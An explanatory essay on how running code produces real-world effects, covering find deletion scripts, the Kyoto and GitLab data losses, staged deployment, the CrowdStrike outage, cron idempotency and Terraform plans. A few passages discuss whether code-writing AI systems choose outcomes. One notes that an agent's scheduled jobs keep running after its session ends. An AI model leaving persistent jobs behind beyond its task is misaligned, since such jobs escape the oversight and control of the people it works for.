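# Programs as Actions: How Running Code Blurs Producing an Artifact and Causing an Outcome

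## What a program is before and after it runs

A computer program is a list of instructions, written as text, that a computer can carry out. People keep programs in files, send them to one another and print them in textbooks, and until a program runs, it affects the world no more than any other document does. When it runs, it may only work out a number and display it, but it may also delete records, send a payment, start a hundred rented servers or sell shares. The program text is an *artifact*, which a person can read, store and judge without running it. The *outcome* is the state of the world after the program has run, including what has happened to people and other systems.

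Software engineers have always dealt with the gap between a program's text and what happens when it runs. The gap also matters for AI systems that write code, because it is unclear whether such a system is only producing text or also acting on the world through that text.

### A script that deletes old files

A single line of code is enough to show the difference. The GNU project makes free versions of the standard Unix tools, among them `find`, which locates files. In its manual, GNU's *Deleting Files* works through several ways of clearing out a folder and settles on this one:

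`find /var/tmp/stuff -mtime +90 -delete`

The line directs `find` to go through the folder `/var/tmp/stuff`, pick out whatever nobody has modified in over 90 days, and delete it.

A reader who knows the language can check, without running the command, whether it is spelled correctly, names the intended folder, and matches the rule "older than 90 days". The rule is less simple than it looks because `find` drops the fraction from a file's age in days before comparing it. Linux Uprising's *How To Delete Files Older Or Newer Than N Days Using find* (2019) points out that `-mtime +1` therefore does not match a file last modified 1 day and 23 hours ago. Similarly, `+90` does not match a file that is 90 days and 23 hours old, but matches it an hour later. Word order also matters because `find` evaluates the line as one expression. GNU warns that if `-delete` comes first, `find` will try to delete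 everything below the starting folder, regardless of age. A careful reader can catch that mistake before running the command.

When someone runs the line, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program. The process reads the folders, checks the dates of the files, and makes a separate request to the operating system for each file it deletes. The result now depends on facts that are not in the text, such as the time on the computer's clock, the files present, and the permissions of the account that started the process. Some of these can change during the run. GNU describes an attack on an older form of the command, which passes the file names to a separate deletion program. Suppose an administrator's account is running the command. If an attacker replaces the folder at the right moment with a link to `/etc`, where Unix keeps system settings, the deletion program removes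 the system's password file instead of a scrap file with the same name. Nobody could predict that deletion from the command alone. The `-delete` form prevents this attack because it removes each file from inside the folder that holds it. An observer at this stage can judge what the process is doing and with whose permissions, and can still stop it.

After the process ends, the disk has changed, and the program's text is a poor guide to whether the change was good. *Delete Old Files ONLY If Newer Files Exist* (jbreland, 2010) describes a nightly job that its author, an administrator, used to remove backups more than two days old, with a command very like GNU's. Then the job that made new backups failed. The deletion job kept running the same command each night, and by the time he noticed, about a week later, it had removed every backup he had for the affected systems.

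Kyoto University lost far more in December 2021. The backup script on its supercomputer used `find` to delete log files older than 10 days, and the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), revised the script, partly to give a variable a more readable name. According to HPE's letter of apology, quoted in translation by the technology news site The Stack, HPE overwrote the old script while it was still running. The computer picked up the new text partway through, so the variable had no value and the command deleted files in the main storage instead of logs. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) put the loss at about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 groups, and the backups could not restore the files of four of them. On HPE's account, the damage occurred because the process ran the beginning of one script and the end of another, a combination that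 nobody had written or could have reviewed. Kyoto University later changed its backups so that a file deleted from the main storage is no longer deleted from the copy at the next synchronisation.

### Side effects, and where they fall

HPE wrote that it had not been aware of the "side effects" of releasing the script in this way, by which it meant unwelcome surprises. Programmers also use *side effect* more broadly, for any change a running program makes beyond returning a value, whether or not anyone wanted the change. `find` returns a number called the exit status, which is nonzero if a deletion failed. Deleting the files is a side effect in this sense, even though it is the reason for running the command.

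How much a program's side effects matter depends on where it runs, even if its text is the same. *Production* is the live system that real users, money and data depend on, such as Kyoto's storage. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where code can run without touching production, such as a spare machine with a copy of the folder.

An easier precaution is the *dry run*, which previews a program's changes without making them. GNU notes that users often test a `find` command with `-print`, which lists the matching files, before they add `-delete`. But adding `-delete` makes `find` go through the folders in a different order, which disables `-prune`, the option for skipping a folder. The preview could therefore leave out files that the real run would reach, so GNU advises people to set the same order explicitly when they test. A preview also shows only the changes the program would make. On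 the night the last of jbreland's old backups were deleted, a list of them would have looked normal because it would not have shown that new backups had stopped arriving.

A program is *idempotent* if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. The deletion script is idempotent when two runs follow closely, because the second has nothing left to delete. A run a week later will delete more files, since others will have passed the limit by then. A script that pays a supplier £500 is not idempotent, because an accidental second run pays another £500.

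The deletion script is also *imperative* code, a series of commands to carry out. *Declarative configuration* instead describes a desired state, and another program determines how to reach it. For example, an entry in a settings file could specify that nothing in the folder should be more than 90 days old. The entry contains no command to delete anything, but the program that manages the folder will still delete older files once it compares the entry with the disk.

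### The control loop

Engineers describe machines that regulate something, such as temperature or speed, as control loops, and the same description fits programs. In a control loop, a *sensor* measures some part of the world, a *controller* determines the response, and an *actuator* makes the change. In a heated room, the thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat's controller compares the reading with the temperature on the dial, and the switch and boiler together are the actuator. The boiler warms the air until the thermometer reaches the temperature on the dial, and the controller then switches the boiler off.

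The deletion script does all three jobs while it runs. It reads the dates on the files, compares them with the limit and has the operating system remove the old ones. Strictly, the actuator includes the operating system and the account's permissions, because without the right to delete, the process would still read and compare the dates but change nothing. Other programs do only some of these jobs. A program that draws a graph of free disk space only senses. One that recommends files for deletion senses and decides, and the administrator who acts on the list is the actuator. The text of a program that nobody has run does none of the three jobs, just as a drawing of a thermostat doesn't control the temperature.

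In these terms, jbreland's command lacked a sensor to detect whether new backups were arriving. It checked only the age of the old ones, and he named the missing check in the title of his post.

### Lehman's three classes of program

Meir Lehman's *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) gives the standard account of how programs differ in their relation to the world. Lehman had been studying since the late 1960s how IBM's operating system OS/360 grew from release to release, and he wanted to explain why software needs so much work after it is finished. By his figures, about 70 percent of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance and the rest to development. He sorted programs into three classes, S, P and E.

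An S-program is one that a specification defines completely. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017), a summary that quotes heavily from the paper, gives examples such as finding the lowest common multiple of two numbers and placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The programmer's only real concern is to solve the problem as stated. Later changes may make the program faster or more elegant, but they must not change its answers.

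A P-program solves a real problem by approximation. Chess, for example, has exact rules, and a program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game and choosing the move that leaves the best result against a perfect opponent. There are far too many continuations for any computer to examine, so a working chess program has to approximate, and people judge it by how well it plays.

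An E-program, or embedded program, mechanises a human or social activity, as operating systems, stock-control software and share-trading programs do. The 2020 blog post *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, a summary of Lehman's paper of the same title, quotes his central sentence: "The program has become a part of the world it models." People change their habits once they have the program, and their new habits create demands that its designers did not face. Lehman and Ramil write in *Software Evolution* (2003) that installing and using a system changes, and to some extent controls, the field it works in. Lehman also concluded in 1980 that an E-program, considered as a model of its surroundings, has to include a model of itself and of the effects of running it.

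Correctness therefore means something different for an E-program. For an S-program, it is a mathematical relation between the program's text and a fixed specification, and the programmer is free to include or omit any property the specification leaves out, according to Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*. The acceptability of an E-program depends on the results it delivers to its users and to others with a stake in it. No specification can guarantee those results in advance, because every specification rests on assumptions about the world that can become false without any change to the code. Lehman accepted that an E-program could be "formally correct but useless", and that it could violate its specification and still serve its users well. jbreland's command satisfied a clear specification, "delete backups more than two days old", on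 the night it deleted his last backup.

The boundaries between the classes are loose. Lehman and Ramil later dropped the P class because they thought its members mostly fit one of the other two, and they conceded that the remaining definitions still needed to be made precise. They also noted that S-type components take on E-type characteristics once they run in a live system. In *Evolution in software systems*, Lehman, Wernick and colleagues (2006) proposed a refinement of the scheme. In a blog post, the programmer Schwab (2024) counts even basic Unix commands as E-programs because so many people use them. Schwab also asks whether E is a kind of program or a way of working, in which the programmer predicts the effects of code that will itself change the conditions of the prediction. The second reading seems better for the deletion script. The same line is an S-program as a textbook exercise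 and an E-program on a university's research storage, so its class can't be determined from the code alone and depends on how it is used.

### The confinement claim

A chess program that searches ahead is a *planner*, a system that selects its output by predicting and comparing consequences. An ordinary thermostat is not a planner, since it responds to the present temperature and predicts nothing. A *consequentialist* system chooses outputs for their expected outcomes. The term describes how the system selects outputs and does not refer to the ethical theory of the same name. The chess program is consequentialist in this sense, but the only outcomes it compares are board positions. It may play better than any human without choosing any move for its effect on the opponent's mood or the electricity supply.

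Chess is the easy case for the *confinement claim*, which holds that an AI can be highly capable in one domain without steering outcomes outside it. Programming is a harder case and a better test. People write a great deal of code in order to run it, and running it can affect disks, bank accounts and markets, even though the code itself looks like a purely intellectual product that a reader can check like a proof. The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) described programming as matching some part of a real-world activity to the symbol manipulation that a running program can do. If he was right, the activity outside the computer is part of the programmer's subject from the start, and it is not obvious where the domain of programming ends. Code is also an unusual case in the related dispute over AI that only gives answers and leaves the acting to people, because acting on code can take no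 more than running it.

Whether the confinement claim holds for an AI that writes code depends partly on whether the AI anticipates what the code will do. It might produce the deletion script only because such lines commonly follow such requests, without predicting any effect on a disk, or it might predict which files the script will delete and how much space that will free. No method can determine from the text alone what every possible program will do, but an author can often foresee enough to prefer one script to another.

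The other condition is that the system is scored on those effects. Its trainers might read the script and mark it against the 90-day rule, or they might run it and score the free space on the disk or the number of user complaints over the following month. An AI could meet only one of the conditions, by foreseeing effects that don't change its score or by being scored on effects it never predicted. When both hold, it is an open question whether the AI is still only producing an artifact or has begun to choose outcomes and use programs to bring them about.

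## How deployment pipelines and scheduled jobs start code running

jbreland's last backup disappeared one night when the computer's clock started a deletion job he had scheduled earlier. Code in production often starts like this. People decide in advance when it should run, and it then runs without any further decision from them. The trigger is usually either a clock or an event, such as an engineer adding a change to her team's shared code.

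### From a merged change to a running service

A team of programmers keeps its code in a *repository*, which stores every version. An engineer saves a set of edits there as a *commit* and then asks to *merge* it, which means adding it to the team's current version. In many companies, the merge starts a *deployment pipeline*, a program that installs the new version in production through a series of steps. When every step after the merge is automatic, engineers call this *continuous deployment*.

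Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, works this way. Clare Liguori, one of its engineers, described its pipelines in a 2020 article, which AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. In an earlier job, she spent hours releasing each small fix by hand and checking whether it had broken anything. At Amazon, she merges a change, then usually forgets about it and starts the next task.

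After the merge, the pipeline builds the program by translating its source code into a form the servers can run. It tests small parts of the program against simulated versions of the services they depend on, with no network access, and then packages and signs the result. Next it installs the package in several test environments. The last, which AWS calls gamma, is as close to production as the team can make it, with the same alarms, and the tests there use the service as a customer would. A service being tested in gamma typically calls the live versions of services that other teams own, so a test can have side effects in those teams' production systems.

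To install anything in production, the pipeline needs credentials, the keys that prove a process has permission to make a change. AWS advises government agencies to deploy through pipelines instead of by hand, to give each person and program only the permissions it needs, and to keep people away from live systems and data as far as possible. The advice makes sense as security, but with this setup an engineer who can't log in to any production server can still change what all of them do if a colleague approves the text she submits. In the control loop, the pipeline and its credentials are part of the actuator, and she can use it without holding any credentials herself.

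AWS installs a new version in steps, a practice called *staged release*. The pipeline starts with "one box", such as a single server, which typically handles at most 10 percent of the requests in its area. If nothing goes wrong, it replaces the rest of the servers in that area in batches of up to a third. The first wave covers one quiet region, the second covers a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code, and later waves cover many regions in parallel. The pipeline typically pauses for at least an hour after updating one box, at least 12 hours after the first wave, and at least two to four hours after each later wave. A change takes four or five business days to reach the whole world.

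During the release and the waiting periods, the deployment system monitors alarms for failed requests, slow responses and overloaded machines. If an alarm goes off, the system performs a *rollback*, reinstalling the previous version, often before the engineer on call has begun to look at the problem. The one box has its own alarms because averaging across the whole service might hide its faults. The pipeline also holds back new releases while an alarm is active, and at night, at weekends and on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond. Another AWS guide, *Implement change*, describes a quicker remedy called a feature flag, a setting that turns one feature on or off. A team can install the code with the feature off, turn it on later, and turn it off again without a rollback.

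Rolling back a deployment restores the earlier program but does not always undo what the faulty version did. It cannot unsend an email, and some changes to stored data are permanent. During a staged release, old and new code run side by side for a while, so AWS tests whether each version can read what the other writes. The trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 followed a partial deployment.

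### The last human judgement

In an AWS pipeline, the colleague who reviews a change before the merge is the last person to judge it. AWS's sample checklist for these reviews covers tests, but also whether the author can merge the change immediately, whether the change can reach production without triggering alarms, and whether the team can roll it back afterwards. To answer the last two, the reviewer has to predict what will happen when the code runs, not just check that it is well written.

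Suppose that a team keeps the deletion script from the previous section in its repository, and an engineer changes `+90` to `+9`. The new line is still valid. Under an older arrangement, a reviewer's approval would only have added the change to the repository, and an administrator would still have had to decide whether to install it. Under continuous deployment, the approval leads to the deletion of every file between 9 and 90 days old in the folder on every server that runs the script. Later checks might well miss the problem. A test machine may have no old files worth keeping, and alarms for errors and slow responses would not go off because the deletions succeed. Rolling back the change would not recover the deleted files.

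Tests and alarms stop many changes after approval, and an engineer can always step in. But the team wrote those tests and alarms before a given change reached production, so they catch only the kinds of failure that somebody foresaw. Most of the time, nobody is watching the release. In effect, the reviewer approves installing the change everywhere unless one of these alarms goes off.

Some companies require manual approval later in the process. An example pipeline from AWS places it between the gamma test stage and production. According to an AWS reference design, such approvals are most common where automation can't assess the risk. In these pipelines, a reviewer approves the code, and somebody else approves running it in production after seeing how it behaved in tests.

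When someone last judges code before it runs matters more as AI systems write more of it. The highest published shares of AI-written code are companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers approving it. Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026) gives the Russian technology company Yandex's own figure as 90 percent of new lines in November 2026.

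These companies count different things, and two of them, Anthropic and Google, sell the kind of system they are measuring. EconoTimes notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania* reports on a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed records from more than 700 software firms up to March 2026. AI agents made 10.8 percent of all requests to merge code. This is consistent with the companies' figures, since an engineer may submit an agent's code under her own name. After firms adopted agents, the amount of code rose by 30 percent on average, and the average time from a merge request to the merge rose by 49 percent.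 The share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes almost doubled. Reviewers were evidently still checking the extra code, although AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of the review comments.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Its response includes having Claude automatically review proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

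### Sending an update to 1 percent first

Staged release can limit how many machines a faulty update crashes. Suppose a company has 10 million machines to update, and the update crashes every machine it reaches. If the company sends it to all of them at once, all 10 million fail. If it sends the update to 1 percent first, waits, and stops when it notices the crashes, only 100,000 fail.

The calculation assumes that somebody, or some alarm, notices. Let *N* be the number of machines, *s* the share in the first stage, and *d* the probability of detecting the fault before the second stage, which covers all the remaining machines. The expected number of failures is then

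*sN* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*N*

If detection is certain, this gives the 100,000 above. If the chance of detection is 90 percent, it gives 100,000 plus a tenth of 9.9 million, or 1,090,000. Cutting the first stage to 10,000 machines lowers that total only to 1,009,000. Keeping the first stage at 1 percent and raising the chance of detection to 99 percent lowers it to 199,000. Once the first stage is fairly small, better monitoring helps far more than shrinking that stage further.

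Rare faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes one machine in 100,000, sending it to all 10 million machines crashes about 100 of them. A first stage of 100,000 machines would have one crash on average, but about 37 percent of the time it would have none and the release would go ahead. A fault that appears only on the last day of the month will also pass a 12-hour wait. AWS therefore has some pipelines wait for both a set length of time and a minimum number of uses of the new code, such as 100 requests of a certain type.

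Waiting is also risky when the update closes a security hole, because 99 percent of the machines remain exposed while the company studies the other 1 percent. AWS lets teams shorten the waits for urgent fixes, but only after its most senior engineers have reviewed the change, and the team then monitors the release.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that customers install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows sensors, and machines that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected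 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike updated its customers' machines in two ways, and it took much more care with one than with the other. It treated new versions of its sensor program as code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each version went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, described suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sent it out often so that sensors could recognise new attacks without a new version of the program. An automatic validator checked this content, but CrowdStrike didn't release it in stages, and customers couldn't delay it.

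CrowdStrike's update of 19 July, which it classed as Rapid Response Content, contained values for the sensor to compare with activity on the machine. CrowdStrike wrote that this content "is not code or a kernel driver," which is right in the narrow sense that the file contained no instructions for the processor. But a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter read those values, and they determined what it did next.

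CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a value that the sensor's code failed to supply. The sensor contains templates, and each item of Rapid Response Content is a template that CrowdStrike's engineers have filled in. In February 2024, the company added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first this made no difference, because every item based on this template had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. One of the two items in the July update had a specific criterion there instead. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value from the list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

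Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The tool that builds the sensor did not compare the number of fields with the number of values, and the interpreter did not check the length of the list before reading from it. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike grew more confident after a stress test passed in March and the forms it released in March and April caused no trouble. The validator did check the July forms, but it too was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Running the new forms through the interpreter itself before the release would have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike did not do this.

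The damage spread as far as it did because CrowdStrike had not staged the release. Machines crashed at the next message of the relevant type from Windows, so even a short wait between stages would probably have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected later, but it did not fix those that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. By 29 July about 99 percent of the sensors were online again.

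CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks, begun releasing Rapid Response Content in stages, and let customers choose when and where to receive it. AWS pipelines were already releasing settings in stages in 2020, with automatic rollback, because a bad setting can affect production just as bad code can. How much checking CrowdStrike's file needed depended on what it could make other programs do, so the company's distinction between content and code, though accurate, was a poor guide.

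### Jobs that start at a set time

The other common trigger is a clock. On Unix systems a program called `cron` runs all the time in the background and starts other programs according to a table. An entry might look like this:

`0 2 25 * * /opt/pay/suppliers`

The five fields before the command stand for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, and an asterisk means "any". At 02:00 on the 25th of every month, `cron` will start a program that, in this example, pays 400 suppliers £500 each.

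If a machine is off at 02:00, a job scheduled for that time does not run, and ordinary `cron` won't start it later. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes how Google built a version that runs on several machines to avoid depending on one. It explains that standard `cron` starts a job and keeps no record of what happened to it. A related program, `anacron`, stores the time of the last launch and runs missed jobs once the machine is back on, but only handles jobs that run once a day or less often.

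A second machine with the same table of scheduled jobs can guard against a missed run, but both machines may then start the job at 02:00 and pay every supplier twice, for a total of £1,000 each. If the second machine starts the job only when the first has failed, it has to detect whether the first failed before or after starting the job. If it gets this wrong, suppliers are paid either twice or not at all.

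Runs can also overlap on one machine. Suppose the company switches to an hourly job that reads a list of 350 unpaid invoices at the start and pays five a minute, so each run of that length takes 70 minutes. At 10:00 the run that began at 09:00 still has 50 invoices to pay. The new run's list includes the same 50, so the company pays them twice. *The Exactly-Once Illusion*, an online guide to schedulers, lists the options that one scheduling system, Temporal, offers for overlapping runs: skip the new run, queue it, stop the old one, or let both continue. Skipping or queueing would suit a payment job. Stopping the old run would leave the company unsure which payments had gone through.

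Google's data centres fit scheduled work into spare capacity. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* warns that such jobs may start late, with no fixed limit on the delay, or lose their machine to more urgent work partway through. The time in the table is then only the earliest a payment might go out.

Suppose a scheduler sends a request to start a payment job and receives no reply. The missing reply could mean either that the request was lost and the job never ran, or that the job ran and the confirmation was lost. If the scheduler never repeats a request whose result is unknown, the job runs once or not at all, which is called *at-most-once* execution. If it repeats the request until it receives confirmation, the job runs once or more, which is called *at-least-once* execution. Repeating an idempotent job, such as clearing out temporary files, is harmless. A payment job, however, could miss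 a payment under at-most-once execution or make it twice under at-least-once execution.

Davidovič writes that Google generally prefers skipping a launch to risking a double one. The owner of a job can notice a missed run and start it by hand, but nobody can recall a newsletter that has gone out twice. The preference doesn't suit every job, since payroll, one of his examples, should be neither skipped nor run twice. It also works only if somebody checks for missed runs, so he urges owners to monitor their jobs, for instance by measuring a job's effects independently of the scheduler.

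Google reduces the uncertainty by keeping several copies of the scheduler, only one of which, the leader, may start jobs. The leader records each planned launch with a majority of the copies before starting the job, and makes another record when the launch is complete. It uses Paxos, a method for keeping records consistent across a group of machines even when some of them fail. If the leader fails between the two records, the records show that a launch began and may not have finished. The new leader then looks up the job by name in the system that runs the data centre, and starts it only if it isn't there. The name has to include the scheduled time, as in `suppliers-2026-10-25-0200`. Otherwise the new leader might not identify a completed payment job as this month's, and might start another.

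This shows whether the job started, but not which suppliers it paid. If the job stops after paying 230 of the 400 suppliers and is left alone, the other 170 go unpaid. Restarting it from the beginning pays the first 230 a second £500 each, an overpayment of £115,000.

The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies one intended payment, such as `supplier-0173-2026-10`. The job sends the key with each payment request. The bank's system stores the keys of the payments it has made. If a request arrives with a stored key, the system returns the earlier result and moves no money. The company can rerun the whole job as often as necessary, and each supplier still receives £500. *Design a Distributed Job Scheduler (Airflow / Temporal / Distributed Cron)*, an online engineering handbook, describes the key as the final safety net, behind the scheduler's own measures to avoid double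 runs.

The key has to be derived from the debt so that it stays the same on every retry. If a programmer builds it from the current time, each retry gets a new key and the bank treats it as a new payment. The bank also has to save the key and the payment together, because a crash between the two would again leave it unclear whether the payment was made.

### GitLab's missing backups

A scheduler can start a job on schedule for months while the job achieves nothing. GitLab, which stores other people's code and sells software for running deployment pipelines, discovered this about its own backups on 31 January 2017, as its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes in detail.

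GitLab kept its main database on one server and a copy on another. One evening the copy had fallen too far behind to catch up, and engineers were trying to rebuild it, which required an empty folder on the second server. One of them deleted the folder on the main server by mistake. He stopped the command almost at once, but only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained, according to notes GitLab (2017) published the next day. When the engineers looked for the daily backups, the storage meant to hold them was empty.

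A scheduled job at GitLab was supposed to back up a database every 24 hours with a tool called `pg_dump`. The database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, but the job used version 9.2 of the tool, which stopped with an error. GitLab's software chose the version by looking at the database's files, and because the job ran on a different server without those files, the software defaulted to the older version. The job emailed its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked a form of authentication it required. Nobody at GitLab knew the backups were failing. GitLab concluded that this was because no one was responsible for the backups, so no one had tested whether they could restore anything.

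GitLab recovered most of its data because an engineer had copied the production database by hand for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion. Copying the data back took around 18 hours. The company estimated that it had permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Earlier that evening, part of the load that had put the copy behind came from an unsupervised background job deleting a GitLab employee's account and all the associated data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and someone had scheduled the account for deletion without noticing whose it was. Whoever accepted the report probably considered it routine moderation, but hours later the resulting job was straining the main database.

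Afterwards GitLab set up monitoring of its backups, planned automated tests of restoring them, and decided to make someone responsible for the safety of its data. These measures check for the intended outcome, a working backup, which GitLab's scheduler, like jbreland's, could not detect.

### How long a program outlasts its author

A `cron` entry takes about a minute to write. In ten years, the supplier entry above will start 120 payment runs, and a nightly entry will start more than 3,600 runs. Neither entry has an end date, so each will continue until someone removes it or the machine goes out of service. The author's horizon, the period over which the author works on the program and pays attention to it, can be far shorter than the program's horizon, the period over which it goes on changing the world.

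The effects of a decision can also appear months later. CrowdStrike's faulty template had been on customers' machines for 142 days before a form used its 21st field. On the night GitLab lost data, its database at one point failed to restart because of a setting that someone had applied almost a year earlier and that had caused no trouble until then. An author who watched even the first hundred runs would not have seen either problem.

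By the time a problem appears, the people who understood the program may no longer work on it. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* describes a "haunted graveyard of batch jobs" that its teams were reluctant to touch. Changing the jobs was slow manual work, and they lacked the monitoring and gradual release that user-facing services had by default. A late job seldom affected users immediately, so typically nobody got an alert.

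An AI's code can keep running after its working session ends. A coding agent may finish its task in two minutes and stop, but a job it added to the schedule will run that night and every night afterwards. Neither a time limit on the session nor training that limits how far ahead the AI plans would by itself limit how long its programs keep running.

Engineers can instead limit the program by giving a scheduled job an end date or credentials that expire unless someone renews them. AWS recommends continuously removing unused permissions, but this helps less with a forgotten job that runs every night, because the job uses its permissions on each run and so would keep them.

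## Infrastructure as code

A nightly job runs the same commands each time until someone removes it. Engineers also write declarative configuration files that specify which servers, networks and permissions should exist, a practice they call *infrastructure as code*. The effects of these configurations can be much harder to foresee than those of a rule about old files in one folder.

### From a text file to a running database

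Cloud providers such as AWS let customers order a server, a database or a private network by having a program send a request over the internet. Nobody at the provider has to read the order. Terraform, a tool made by the company HashiCorp, turns text files into such requests. A shortened description of a database might look like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  engine            = "postgres"
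  instance_class    = "db.t3.micro"
  allocated_storage = 5
  storage_encrypted = false
}
```

The first line gives the type of object and a name the engineer chose, `courses`. The other lines specify the database software, the size of the machine, 5 gigabytes of storage and no encryption. Other blocks could describe the private network around the database and the servers that may connect to it. Permissions are blocks too, so an engineer can give a program the right to delete databases by adding a few lines of text and applying them.

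HashiCorp's *How Terraform works with plugins* describes Terraform's two parts. The core reads the files, keeps the records and determines what to change, and a plugin for each service sends requests to that service. In the control loop, the core is the controller, and the AWS plugin, the credentials it uses and AWS's own systems are parts of the actuator.

### The plan and apply cycle

Terraform first reads the configuration, a set of files describing what should exist. It then reads the *state file*, which records what Terraform already manages. The configuration might call a server `foo` while AWS calls it `i-abcd1234`, and the state file links the two names. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes had no state file and put labels on the objects themselves, but the company dropped this approach because some objects and some providers don't support labels.

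Terraform next performs a *refresh*, in which it queries the provider for the current settings of each object in the state file and updates its records. It also builds a *dependency graph*, a map of which steps must happen before others. If the database block refers to a network, for example, Terraform has to create the network before the database and destroy them in the reverse order.

Terraform then compares the configuration with the refreshed records and displays the changes needed to make the infrastructure match the configuration. This dry run is called the *plan*, and an engineer can get it by running `terraform plan`. The command `terraform apply` carries out the changes. By default, it first makes a fresh plan and asks for approval, but the `-auto-approve` option skips the approval step. Terraform works on up to 10 objects at a time, starting each one once everything it depends on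 is ready, and records the results in the state file.

A plan can become outdated before it is applied, so HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* advises engineers to check the final version again just before applying it. Some tests of AI-written configurations never apply them. For example, *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) scored whether a file was valid, produced a plan and met written policies.

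Terraform calculates how to make the objects match the text. Despite the word "plan", it is not a planner in the sense that a chess program is, because it does not compare the result with alternatives or predict how it will affect the people who use the database.

What Terraform does with an object depends first on whether the object appears in each of the two files:

| In the configuration? | In the state file? | What `terraform apply` does |
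|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Creates a new object |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing if the settings match; otherwise changes or replaces the object |
| No | Yes | Destroys the object |
| No | No | Leaves it alone |

The table has no column for whether the object exists at AWS. The refresh checks this, but only for objects in the state file. If someone has deleted a server listed there by hand, Terraform detects that it is missing and creates another. But Terraform does not check for a live database that is missing from the state file, so it plans to create a second one.

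Applying a configuration is idempotent only as long as the state file is kept. A second run straight after the first normally changes nothing. If the state file is lost between the two runs, the second run tries to create every resource again.

### A one-word edit that replaces a database

Suppose an engineer changes the last setting in the example from `false` to `true` to encrypt the data. AWS allows customers to turn on encryption only when they create a database, according to AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance*. The AWS plugin therefore marks this setting as one that requires a new object, and Terraform plans to destroy the database and create another. A reviewer who reads only the edit sees a sensible security measure, while the plan's summary line reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".

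If the engineer approves, Terraform by default deletes the old database and then creates an empty, encrypted one with the same settings. The next plan will show that no changes are needed, because the configuration describes the database's settings and not the records customers have stored in it. An engineer can tell Terraform to create the replacement before deleting the original, but the replacement will still be empty.

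A user of HashiCorp's forum asked about this problem in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. He had added the encryption setting to a live database, and Terraform's plan would have destroyed the database. Terraform rejected the plan because he had earlier set `prevent_destroy`, which blocks any plan that would destroy the object. Another user traced the planned destruction to the `ForceNew` flag in the plugin's source code. To encrypt an existing database safely, an engineer has to create a new one and move the data across.

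Other edits to the same block are harmless. HashiCorp's *Upgrade RDS major version* shows that Terraform can change the database software's version in place, whereas changing the "family" of the associated group of settings destroys and replaces that group. The configuration doesn't show which edits will cause a replacement. That depends on what the provider's systems allow and how the plugin implements the change, so a reviewer needs to see the plan as well as the edited text.

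### Deleted lines and drift

If an engineer deletes the `find` command from a script, the old files stay on the disk. But if an engineer deletes the database's block from a Terraform configuration, the next apply destroys the database, because it is still listed in the state file but no longer in the configuration. Terraform also keeps a copy of the dependencies in the state file, so it can destroy resources in the right order after their blocks are gone.

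An engineer might delete the block because she wants to get rid of the database, or only because she wants to manage it some other way. Terraform destroys the database in both cases unless she replaces the block with one that makes Terraform drop the database from its records and leave it running. OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, calls this operation "forget". As HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns, the `prevent_destroy` option does not help here, because she deleted it along with the block. AWS has a separate deletion protection setting that belongs to the database itself, so it remains in force after the block is gone.

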